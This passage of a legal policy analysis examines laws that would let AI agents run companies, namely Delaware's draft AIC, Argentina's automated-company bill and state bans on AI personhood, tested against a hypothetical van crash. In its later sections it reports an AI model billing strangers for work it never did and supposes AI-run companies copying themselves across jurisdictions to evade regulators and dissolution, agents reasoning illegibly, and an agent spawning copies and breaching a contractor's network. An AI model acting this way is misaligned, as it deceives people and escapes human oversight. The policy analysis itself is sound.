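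On this reading, the cyclist can collect the whole $400,000, and the company keeps $100,000 as its minimum capital. The member pays for the accident even if no one proves that it did anything wrong, so the shield does not protect it.

The wording considerably supports this reading. The draft counts "contingent liabilities", so the duty to add money could begin at the crash, before any judgment. That duty continues even if the member itself dissolves. Delaware's existing LLC act also lets creditors enforce contributions, but ordinarily only those a member has promised. In one Delaware court opinion, for example, a lender sued a company's co-founder who had never made the contribution required by the LLC agreement. The draft's formula does not limit the contribution to a promised amount, because it grows with the company's debts.

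A court could also adopt a much narrower reading. Section 81-303 protects the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". The exceptions for fraud and for business outside the stated purpose would be nearly pointless if the member had to fund every debt anyway. The draft also lets a court dissolve an AIC for inadequate capital, which suggests that the usual remedy is to close the company. Zeberkiewicz has described the liability shield as the reason a business would join the trial.

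On the narrower reading, the member must provide the minimum and maintain it in ordinary business, but does not have to replace what is lost because of an accident. The cyclist could enforce payment of only the $40,000 that was missing before the crash. This reading is probably closer to what the drafters intended, though it is hard to reconcile with their decision to count contingent liabilities.

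| | Member adds | Cyclist collects | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading, member can pay in full | $440,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Broad reading, member has only $150,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 | $190,000 |
| Narrow reading | $40,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The situation in the second row is a real danger because the member in the trial is always an entity, and its owners ordinarily have limited liability too. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to stay that way. If the demand for money bankrupted the member, the member would lose its membership and the AIC would dissolve.

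Because the AIC was below its minimum capital at the time of the crash, the cyclist can also argue that it was merely the member's instrument or agent. This argument does not depend on the contribution rules. If the company had held the full $100,000, the cyclist would first have to show that this was too little for an uninsured fleet of vehicles. The draft allows that argument because it requires enough capital for the particular business as well as the fixed minimum.

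The cyclist never received the disclosures, because an AIC gives them only to counterparties. An applicant must describe the risks to bystanders, but the committee has to decide only whether the plan would protect counterparties if the test fails.

Not having seen the disclosures may help the cyclist in court. A counterparty agrees to use the Court of Chancery by going ahead with a transaction, but the cyclist made no transaction, so he or she could probably sue in an ordinary court, before a jury. The AIC might argue that the crash arose "in connection with" a customer's delivery, but that would be a strained reading.

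One of the required disclosures also describes the shield as applying "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation". The cyclist could argue that the shield therefore doesn't protect the member from a claim over the collision. The argument has some force, because the draft makes its rules on AICs subject to its rules on the trial. But the phrase comes from a description of a notice, while section 81-303 covers any liability of the company, so a court might give it little weight.

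The draft applies Delaware law to the member's liability, but a crash could happen in another state. The Innovation Attorney reports that scholars are asking whether that state's courts would respect the liability shield if one of its residents sued.

### Capital in place of an accountable owner

In the abstract of *Agents, Inc*, on the accountability of AI agents, Werbach argues that the law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and, where the risks are significant, ensure that funds are available. The Delaware draft identifies the member in a public certificate, requires a log of the agent's actions and sets a minimum capital meant to provide the funds.

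Once the company is liable, the cyclist can collect from its reserve without proving that any human was careless, as a claim against the owner would require. The draft also forbids the company to pay money to its member if this would leave the company with too little capital, and a member who knowingly takes such a payment has to return it.

But a reserve covers losses only up to its size. On the narrow reading, $100,000 would pay a quarter of the cyclist's damages. The Secretary of State would have to set the minimum before any AIC had an accident, and the same figure could be far too high for a company that designs greeting cards and far too low for one that runs vans. A minimum of $400,000 would cover this accident, but the money would mostly sit idle, and few small businesses could afford it. Liability insurance could cover a large loss at a much lower yearly cost. The draft allows an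 AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

### The case for the bill and the conflict of interest

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez start from a 2023 essay in *Science* that Nay co-wrote, which argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They think a ban on such companies would fail, and that giving them a legal identity creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. They warn that if the United States does not offer a supervised legal form, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

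The offshore argument is weak. Someone determined to avoid the law can already use an ordinary LLC, or no company at all, and would have little reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The AIC would mainly attract businesses that want official approval, and those are already among the easiest to find and sue. The supervised trial might still be worthwhile because officials would learn how such companies fail.

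Callahan argued that AI agents are already making transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. As evidence of such transactions, he cited Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. It is an odd example of missing accountability, because the bank and its customers are easy to identify. On the narrow reading of the draft, a corporation that moved its delivery business into an AIC would reduce what the cyclist could count on from $400,000 to $100,000.

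Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. At a meeting in June, Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) objects that the plan was presented to the public in an article by the official who would run the program and the founder of Norm Ai, a firm that helped design it. Norm Ai could profit from the law. The Innovation Attorney explains that the firm's software checks an AI agent's actions against the agent's authority and records them, which fits the draft's log requirement. However, the draft does not require an AIC to buy that software, and the article presenting the plan disclosed both writers' roles.

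The Secretary of State's position is the more serious problem. The Secretary would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital, while the state collected a tax from every AIC. A low minimum would attract more companies but leave less money to compensate accident victims. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the wish for revenue had influenced the committee's decisions, because the courts could not review those decisions under the usual procedure and most of the records would be confidential.

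### Congress's questions and the bill's status

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the AIC. TechSpot reports that Comer wanted details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and that he was concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

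Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, and Clark (2026), in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies*, still described it as a proposal on December 1. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to take it up in 2027. The bill will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. If it became law in June 2027, the program would have to start by that December.

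## Argentina's bill for AI-run companies and US state bans on AI personhood

Delaware's draft would let an AI agent manage a company but would require exactly one owner. In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government has proposed a bill for what newspapers call companies without humans, though it requires more human involvement than its publicity suggests. Some US states have barred legal personhood for AI, but these bans probably don't stop anyone from forming a memberless LLC.

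### What the Argentine bill would create

The government sent the bill to the Senate at the end of May 2026. It would repeal Law 19.550, Argentina's general law on companies, according to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026). Most of its roughly 270 articles deal with ordinary matters such as mergers, accounts and shareholders' meetings, but press coverage focused on the few about AI. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026), for example, reported that the law would allow "companies without humans". Current law requires a company to have people, or other companies that people represent, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*.

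Article 14 of the Argentine government's draft bill, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines an automated company as a company of any standard type that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm that its AI systems cause.

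The definition concerns who does the work and doesn't mention owners or managers, so "without humans" means something close to "without staff". Luna's shop in San Francisco would not qualify because it employs clerks.

The bill also creates a separate type of company for DAOs. Such a DAO runs wholly or partly on a protocol, which the draft defines as the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. A company that uses a blockchain only to keep its records doesn't count. The founding document has to identify the protocol's code, and the DAO has 30 days to register any replacement.

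### The humans the bill requires

Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported that even a DAO would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The claim about the representative is correct. Article 260 requires one or more humans to represent the DAO in every act that needs human intervention, and the public registry must record their names.

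The promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the DAO, is a much weaker safeguard than the report suggests. Under Article 262, the promoter has unlimited liability only for debts taken on to form and register the company, such as a lawyer's bill. After registration, the company takes over those debts and the promoter is free of them. The article's subheading, which has a human "on the hook for its debts", is therefore misleading about almost every debt a working business would have. It is also unclear whether the promoter must be human, because the draft requires "human persons" as representatives but only a "person" as promoter, and a company is a person too.

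The draft doesn't support Stanciuc's claim that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who commit to contribute to a business, and the bylaws have to identify them. Those members can be other companies, so a human need not own shares directly, but software can't own them. In a DAO, the protocol must keep every token linked to its holder's identity. A founder who moved all the tokens into wallets controlled by software would break this rule, and the registry can cancel a DAO that breaks it.

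Automated companies are subject to the general rules on administrators, as Argentina calls managers. An administrator must be a human or a legal entity, and an entity must appoint one human to do the job permanently. A DAO can't be an administrator of another company. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain responsible for configuring the system and supervising its results. Like California's AB 316, this makes it hard to blame the software.

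So the bill requires a human manager for most companies, but a founder who argues as Bayern does may find a gap. Article 2 makes the bill's rules defaults unless they are clearly mandatory, and requires judges to treat a rule as a default when in doubt. The gap is widest for the simplified stock company (SAS), a flexible type meant to be quick to register. Article 248 applies the general rules, including the one on administrators, to an SAS only where its members have not agreed otherwise. A founder could therefore write bylaws for an automated SAS that replace the administrators with software.

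A skeptical lawyer might doubt that an SAS could operate without a human representative, because its bylaws must still explain who represents and administers it, and it must publish the names of the members of its management body. But the draft is looser for an SAS than for a DAO. It requires a DAO to have a human representative, but says only that humans "may" represent an SAS. A judge would probably read "may" as a choice between one human and several, not as permission to have none.

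### The argument in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on June 24. He told senators there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Muñoz (2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*) lists the main worries as liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

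Sturzenegger's claim doesn't answer the worry about liability, because a company that has one accident in ten years still needs money to pay for it. He may be right about how often the companies would cause harm, since software might well drive a van better than a tired human.

The bill then stalled, and the governing party revived it in August (Ybarra (2026), *Senado*). Many of the experts at the hearing on August 19 discussed issues other than AI, and the bill could easily fail over such issues. According to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026), the lawyer Carlos Molina Sandoval praised the bill for making disputes within companies quicker and cheaper to settle, while another lawyer, Eduardo Favier Dubois, wanted the Senate to reject it and update the existing law. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill would take powers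 over company registration away from the provinces. The senate of a third province, Corrientes, made the same objection formally in its *Resolución Nº 14*.

At the same hearing Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a retreat on automated companies. She said her party and some others wanted much firmer responsibility for these companies, with human beings who would answer for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called the change radical and reported that Sturzenegger's original text had no such requirement. The draft's rules on administrators contradict that report, at least for most companies. The amendment could still be useful if it closed the gap for the SAS, but senators would have to make it clearly mandatory, because founders could otherwise treat it as another default rule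 under Article 2.

Bullrich's description also leaves some doubt about how much human control the amendment would add. She wanted the management body to include at least one *legal* person, meaning a company, competent to control automated systems. Under the existing draft, that company would have to appoint a human. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the responsible party could be a human or a legal entity.

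Critics still objected after the announcement. In late September the Spanish news agency EFE reported that experts it had consulted saw the bill as a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (carried in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026)). Under the bill the company is the legal person, as in Bayern's technique, although EFE described the bill as giving legal personality to AI. "Impunity" is too strong a word for an automated company whose administrator has a duty to supervise the software. It fits the DAO better, because the people who must give their names would owe very little.

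EFE still called the reform a bill on September 27, and neither house is known to have passed it by early December 2026. A rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would modernize Law 19.550 instead of repealing it. It also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes "human responsibility."

### The accident under the Argentine bill

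Suppose the parcel-delivery business is an automated company in Buenos Aires. The founder owns all of it and has hired an administrator, who leaves the daily decisions to the software. As before, the company has the equivalent of $60,000 and owes the injured cyclist $400,000.

The cyclist would have little trouble winning a claim against the company. Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code already makes the owner of a dangerous thing, such as a moving vehicle, liable for the harm it does without proof of carelessness. Article 14 of the bill confirms that the company can't avoid liability by blaming its software. But the company pays only with its own assets, and the general rules let members set its capital at any amount, unlike Delaware's draft, which has an official minimum.

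For the missing $340,000, the administrator is the best person to sue. If the administrator never looked at three software warnings that a van's brakes were wearing out, that would be a failure to supervise, and the administrator could owe the cyclist the rest. If the administrator had checked the system properly and the crash was a surprise, the cyclist would get nothing more, because under Article 101 administrators are liable only for fault or intent and do not guarantee the company's debts. This is still better for the cyclist than a memberless LLC, where nobody has a continuing duty to watch the software.

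As a member, the founder risks only the promised contribution. A court could set aside the company form if the founder had used it to frustrate other people's rights, and the cyclist would not have to prove intent to defraud. That seems more generous to the cyclist than Wyoming's rules on veil piercing, but the draft also tells courts to use the power sparingly. A judge might hesitate to punish a founder for setting the company's capital low when the law allows any amount.

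The draft is much tougher on sham ownership. Article 20 bans hidden owners and people who lend them their names, and Article 21 makes both liable without limit for what the company can't pay. If the founder had paid a stranger to pose as the owner, the cyclist could pursue both for the whole $340,000.

If the business were a DAO, the cyclist would usually do worse:

| Person | Automated company | DAO |
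|---|---|---|
| Member | Owes nothing more merely as a member | The same |
| Administrator or legal representative | Owes the $340,000 if careless in supervising the software | Owes it only for intent, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the DAO's rules or its instructions |
| Promoter | The draft has no such post | Owes nothing for the accident |

The DAO representative, the human whom the press reports emphasized, is there mainly to sign documents. The representative might have to pay for skipping an inspection that the law required, but probably not for failing to monitor the software, unless the DAO's rules or instructions required monitoring.

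### State laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2022, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023 North Dakota amended the general definition of "person" in section 1-01-49 of its Century Code to exclude AI. Utah's House Bill 249, from 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI.

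All three laws list AI alongside animals and parts of the natural world. Utah's list includes bodies of water, land and plants. The legislators seem to have worried at least as much about natural features gaining legal personhood, as a river did in New Zealand, as about software running a business. That may be why none of these laws deals with who controls a company.

The state bans do have some effect. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would conflict with any of them. A founder in North Dakota also couldn't name software as a member or registered agent, because LLC law reserves those positions for persons, but software probably couldn't have held them before 2023 either.

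Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and bar them from owning property. It would also forbid them to serve as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company, and void any such appointment. The AI's owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of December 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends.

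### Why a personhood ban misses a memberless LLC

Suppose the founder of the delivery business uses Bayern's technique with an ordinary LLC in Idaho. The LLC is a legal person, like any other LLC, but the software is not. Bayern's technique doesn't require the software to be one, so if the founder's withdrawal is valid under LLC law, Idaho's ban on AI personhood gives a court no reason to undo it.

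Utah's wording gives an opponent a slightly stronger argument, because it bars officials from *recognizing* AI personhood as well as granting it. The cyclist's lawyer could argue that an LLC with nobody in it is just the software under another name, so dealing with the company means recognizing the software as a person. I doubt a court would accept this.

The LLC would be the party to every contract and lawsuit, and the same reasoning would threaten any business that lets a program place its orders. Utah's DAO law, which treats some unregistered DAOs much like LLCs, took effect the same year as the ban.

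Ohio's bill comes closer because it deals with positions inside a company. It would block an AI manager of the kind Delaware proposes, at least in a company formed in Ohio. Bayern's founder would reply that nobody has appointed the software to anything, since the operating agreement only makes the company's actions depend on the program's output. The bill's phrase "similar role" is a good answer, because software that buys the vans, hires the mechanics and sets the prices is doing a manager's job even if the agreement never appoints it as one.

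Even so, a void appointment would not give the LLC a human manager or by itself dissolve the company. The property rule would not apply, because the LLC owns the vans. The rule on harm would make only the company responsible, as the software's owner and user.

A founder could also avoid Ohio's rule under the internal affairs doctrine by forming the LLC elsewhere. Ohio could argue that its ban covers every company doing business there, but a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to override the doctrine.

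### Wording that would reach it

A law aimed at memberless LLCs has to regulate companies rather than the legal status of software. The nearest existing model is Wyoming's rule for DAO LLCs, which dissolves a DAO that no natural person controls. If the rule applied to every LLC, it would cover Bayern's technique and two companies that own each other.

The rule would need to define control, which Wyoming's rule does not. A legislature could write, for example, "An LLC must at all times have at least one natural person with the power and the duty to overrule any automated system that makes its decisions. An LLC without such a person for 30 days dissolves. An operating agreement may not vary this section." The words "natural person" prevent another company from filling the post, and the last sentence prevents the argument that the rule is only a default. Because the person would have a duty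 as well as the power to overrule the system, a nominee who had promised never to intervene would be breaking the law.

The legislature could reach companies from other states by making the same requirement a condition of doing business in the state. A rule about local business would be easier to defend than one about another state's company law, though it might still face a constitutional challenge.

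None of these measures would compensate the cyclist. To cover the missing $340,000, a legislature would need another provision, for example one that makes a member whose departure leaves an LLC with no responsible human liable for the harm it does until somebody takes over. Under that rule, the founder who withdrew three years before the crash would owe the money.

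## Whether companies run by AI would weaken or strengthen accountability

A law requiring every company to have a human in control would block harmless experiments as well as fraud, so it needs a better justification than unease. LoPucki (2018) offered one, arguing that companies no human controls would be most successful in crime. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) also argues that humans should stay in control. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should create companies for AI agents to run, so that a court has something to hold responsible when an agent does harm.

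### Why crime might suit a company without humans

LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if software makes its decisions without human participation and the human who created the software can no longer modify it. Bayern's memberless delivery company could meet this definition, but Luna's shop does not, because Andon Labs can overrule Luna.

A criminal program would benefit from having a company. LoPucki gives the example of a program that encrypts people's files and sells them the key for bitcoin. It can collect the ransom without a legal identity, but it needs one to do ordinary business, as Bayern's vending program does. Posing as a human would be fraud, and somebody might check whether the person existed. A company would give the program a genuine identity that anyone can create legally, and other businesses are used to dealing with whichever employee a company sends.

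LoPucki thinks removing the humans makes the company even more dangerous. Even an unscrupulous owner usually has limits, but software with no sympathy for its victims might not. The police can threaten a human owner with prison, and friends and relatives can also apply pressure. Software can also copy itself into a second company, while a human who wants to expand a criminal business has to recruit people and trust them.

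Some evidence supports the point about ruthlessness. In Bottleneck Labs' test of seven AI models, one billed strangers for work it had never done, without being told to. But developers train their models to follow ethical guidelines, with varying success, so the danger depends a good deal on which model a founder picks.

LoPucki expects founders to have several motives for starting such companies, including terrorism, philanthropy and curiosity. People have written computer viruses for no money. A founder might also want to avoid liability. They could hand control to the software with only the instruction to make as much money as possible. If it then committed crimes, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended them, and would have to settle for a lesser charge of launching it recklessly.

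### Four features of company law

The danger comes partly from company law itself, and LoPucki names four features that leave people exposed.

Software can lawfully control most kinds of company, so a legislature that banned one arrangement would leave founders with many others. LoPucki thought Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes "questionable" for a single company with no members, but accepted that two LLCs owning each other would work.

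Companies can also move easily from one state's company law to another's. If Wyoming banned software-run LLCs, the delivery software could form a company in another state, transfer the vans to it, dissolve the old one and have the vans driving the same routes the next morning. LoPucki points out that a human trying to escape a court's reach this way would also have to move.

A business with vans can avoid only some accountability by moving to another jurisdiction. Local accident law still applies to its vans, and a sheriff can still seize one parked in the street. A business that sells online storage could avoid much more by moving.

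Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki observes that a state can't tell the police who controls a company if it never asked, and cites a newspaper's finding that shell companies bought three-quarters of the Los Angeles homes that sold for over $5 million in a three-year period. LoPucki doubted that Congress would make companies report their owners, but it did so in 2021. The Treasury has since exempted domestic companies.

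Finally, states compete for registrations. Company taxes and fees made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004, according to LoPucki, and a company that dislikes a state's rules can pay its fees to another state. Many scholars approve of this competition. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called it "the genius of American corporate law" because it makes states pay attention to what investors want.

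Romano's defense works best for people who chose to deal with the company, such as investors, who can put their money elsewhere if they dislike Delaware's rules. The cyclist didn't choose to deal with the company, but company law still affects what the cyclist can find out and whom the cyclist can sue. LoPucki expects the competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all" and concludes that governments can regain control only if they stop competing to sell registrations.

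Events since 2018 only partly support this. Wyoming's rule on human control of DAO LLCs and the capital requirement in Delaware's draft both add regulation, but a founder can avoid either by forming an ordinary LLC.

### Bayern's answer

Bayern answers that fears like these don't show that the law forbids such companies. They may be a good reason for a legislature to amend its LLC act, but a judge has to apply the act as it stands. LoPucki, whose objection is that the law permits too much, would probably agree.

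The two do disagree about policy. According to LoPucki, Bayern saw "few systematic downsides" to letting software inhabit memberless companies and wanted to permit experiments before regulating them. Bayern reasoned that software with one willing human helper could already do nearly everything such a company could do. If the founder of the delivery company had stayed on as its only member and approved whatever the software decided, the company would have had the same vans and bank account.

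This is a good argument about what the software can do, but it overlooks that a founder who stays on to help can be arrested, and may refuse to go along once the software proposes something criminal. The founder's presence makes little difference in a lawful delivery business, but it could make a large difference in one that brokers assassinations, which one commentator has suggested as a possible use of such companies.

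### What prison adds to a fine

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the ability to enforce meaningful consequences as the most important attribute of legal personhood. Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's argument that a machine corporation, or M-corp, can face nothing worse than a fine or dissolution, while the humans running a competitor also have to consider that somebody might go to prison.

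A simple formula shows why this matters. For a business that considers only money, breaking a rule pays on average when

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. If a human who breaks the rule can also go to prison, it pays only when

*G* > *p* × (*F* + *J*)

where *J* is the amount of money that person would give up to avoid the sentence. For software, *J* is zero.

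Say the delivery company can save $50,000 a year by skipping brake inspections that the law requires. Inspectors have a 10% chance of catching the violation, and the fine is $300,000. The expected fine is $30,000, so the company comes out $20,000 ahead on average.

If a human owner were in charge and deliberately skipping the inspections were a crime, the owner would also risk prison. If the owner would give up $500,000 to avoid prison, the expected cost rises to 10% of $800,000, or $80,000. That is more than the $50,000 saved, so the owner would pay for the inspections.

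A legislature could try to make up for the missing prison sentence with a bigger fine. In this example, any fine over $500,000 would be enough, provided the company could pay it. If the company has only $60,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $6,000 however large the fine is. Inspectors would have to catch it more than 83% of the time to make skipping unprofitable.

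The example assumes that the human faces a real possibility of prison, but much corporate wrongdoing carries no such risk. The carelessness behind an ordinary road accident is usually not a crime, so *J* may be zero for the cyclist's crash whoever runs the business. Losing the threat of prison matters most for deliberate wrongdoing such as fraud. The formula also assumes that the software obeys a rule only when breaking it would cost the company more. A model trained to obey the law might have the brakes inspected even when skipping the inspection would be more profitable.

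Proving a crime could be harder too. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and Hoel and Aguirre warn that an M-corp's intentions would be found in logs of its reasoning that might run to billions of documents (Markovic). Prosecutors can use AI to search the documents, so their number is probably a smaller problem than the fact that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people can't easily read. Such a log might prove nothing in court. Delaware's draft would partly solve this by presuming that an AI manager intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

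### Companies that copy themselves

Dissolution should deter a profitable company more than a fine would, because it ends all future profits. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) relies on a state's power to dissolve companies. It distinguishes the rights of humans, which no state may revoke, from the rights of companies, which exist only because a state created the company. A government that regretted allowing an AI-run company could dissolve it, so the essay treats the problem of switching such a company off as already solved.

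Dissolving a company doesn't delete the software that ran it. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one hacker poses as many users of a network. Here each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

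Courts can undo transfers meant to cheat creditors, so the scheme can fail. But LoPucki found that forming a company could cost as little as $70, while a lawsuit to recover assets from just one sister company would probably cost thousands.

Copies could also protect a business against new laws. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and each has a 90% chance of adopting it. A company with a copy in each would have one surviving copy on average. If the decisions were independent, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten adopted the ban. That chance would be higher if legislatures imitated one another, as they often do. Even so, a company with copies in ten places is much safer than a company in one.

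Companies have accumulated rights over the centuries, which in the United States include spending money to influence elections. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) also worries that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". "Inherits" is too strong for Delaware's AIC, whose owner could replace an AI manager that started funding candidates. It fits a memberless LLC better, because nobody there could object to how the software spent the company's money.

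### One responsible human per company

Hoel and Aguirre want every company that forms or operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. Markovic reports that they would add a national registry giving each AI agent an ID, like a license plate, that links it to a human supervisor. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm.

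*Law at the Speed of AI* observes that responsibility for a corporation's actions ultimately remains tied to identifiable humans. Company law has long been able to assume this because, in practice, a person had to run the corporation, and the main proposal would restore that assumption. If software can run a corporation, only a legal requirement will keep a human in that role.

Hoel and Aguirre concede that they haven't solved the problem of paid stand-ins, but the brake-inspection example helps to show when stand-ins would defeat the rule. Someone who would give up $500,000 to avoid prison should want at least $50,000 a year to take a job with a 10% chance of going there. The company would have to pay this on top of the expected fine of $30,000, which brings the cost of skipping inspections back to $80,000, so the threat of prison would still work.

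But a desperate or badly informed person might accept $5,000. The total cost would then be $35,000, and skipping the inspections would save money. Worse, a stand-in who knew nothing about the brakes might have committed no crime. With no risk of prison, the job would be worth taking for almost any fee.

The rule would therefore need penalties for failing to supervise the software and a limit on how many companies one person may answer for. These would make stand-ins more expensive to hire and easier to convict, though some people would still accept payment to act as one.

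Courts could also look past the stand-in. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that under Australian law, a company's "officers" include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its finances. A definition like this would catch a founder who secretly kept control. It would not help if the software really made every decision, because there would be no hidden human to find.

Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed elsewhere. Without an answer, companies could easily avoid the rule by registering abroad.

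### The A-corp and the problem of telling AI agents apart

Arbel and colleagues' article opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent launches 17 copies of itself, which consult models made by other companies. Three months later, FBI agents come to the house because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

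The investigators need to find out which human was behind the agent that broke in, and which of the many programs count as a single agent. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI's action to a human "thin identity", and compare it to the checks that banks make on their customers. The second question concerns what they call "thick identity", the division of AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. Thick identity would let a court penalize the agent that did the harm.

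Hoel and Aguirre's license plates would provide thin identity, which links an AI agent to a human. Arbel and colleagues think that isn't enough, because the human may be dead, abroad or out of money, and even a careful human can't review every decision an agent makes. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee murdered people, but could not punish the employee. The store can screen its staff and watch for warning signs, but the employee knows what they are planning and can prevent the crime just by not committing it.

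They use a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the units must match the agents' goals. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one won't deter either. Anna might even confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her money before a court could take it. In that case the law has to treat the two as one and punish both.

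Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AI agents would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited powers to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $500 on van parts. Without the certificate, nothing an agent did would count as an act of the company.

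The certificate works better for contracts than for accidents. A parts dealer can refuse an order that arrives without one, but a cyclist can't check for one before being hit by a van. An owner might argue that the software steering the van had no certificate covering a collision, so the crash was not the company's act. A court would probably hold the A-corp liable anyway, since it owned the van and sent it out, but the statute would need to make this clear.

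### Why an A-corp might obey the law

Arbel and colleagues base their scheme on the fact that an AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal. They don't assume that agents are conscious or feel guilt. A-corps would hold the resources, so the agents in charge would have a reason to protect the company's money. These agents would check their subordinates, limit what each one could spend and give wide powers only to agents that shared their goals.

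Some managers would get this wrong, and their companies would waste money, lose to competitors and run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive in the long run to be those whose agents pursue a coherent set of goals together. Each company would then be a thickly identified agent. It would take precautions against accidents, even if none of its agents valued obeying the law for its own sake, because paying damages would leave it less money to pursue its goals.

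This answers part of LoPucki's argument. LoPucki wrote that nobody can deter such a company from its goals, only from particular ways of reaching them. For Arbel and colleagues' argument, deterring harmful methods is enough when the goal is harmless. A company that exists to deliver parcels gains nothing by hitting cyclists, and should buy better brakes if crashes cost more than brakes do. If the goal is to hurt people, damages are just an expense, and the company will pay them for as long as it can. So LoPucki's argument is stronger where terrorists use such companies, but the case for the A-corp is more convincing for ordinary business.

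There is still little evidence that AI agents respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation where readers can watch language models change their behavior as the penalties change. Running a company for months is a harder test, because the agent has to keep taking the penalty into account while doing everything else. Luna lost track of its own staff handbook, and an agent that forgets its rules may also forget the penalties for breaking them, though newer models might do better.

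The expectation that well-run companies will survive is also only partly reassuring. Competition rewards a company for keeping its money, so it rewards obeying the law only where enforcement is good. In the brake example, the A-corp that skipped inspections would be $20,000 a year richer on average than its honest rival. A badly run A-corp might also injure several people before it failed.

### Copies, small reserves and owners without money

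Suppose the delivery A-corp forms a sister company run by a copy of the same software. Both copies are set up to get as many parcels delivered as possible, regardless of which company delivers them. They are like the twins who are happy as long as either succeeds, so a judgment that bankrupts the first company does little to deter them if the second takes over its customers. To deter them, a court would have to treat the two companies as one, but company law normally keeps their debts separate.

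Requiring a human owner would help here. If one person owned both companies, the cyclist's lawyer could see the connection, and LoPucki notes that common control gives a court a basis for disregarding the separation between companies. If each copy had a different owner, the link would be harder to prove, but forming a thousand copies would mean finding a thousand people. That would be slower than registering a thousand memberless LLCs, though stand-ins could make it possible.

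A small reserve is a more basic weakness. Suppose better brake sensors would cost the A-corp $10,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a crash like the cyclist's from 5% to 1%. If the company can pay the full $400,000 in damages, the sensors save it an average of $16,000 a year and are worth buying. If it has only $60,000 to lose, they save it an average of $2,400 a year, which is less than they cost. The company would need at least $250,000 to lose for the sensors to pay for themselves.

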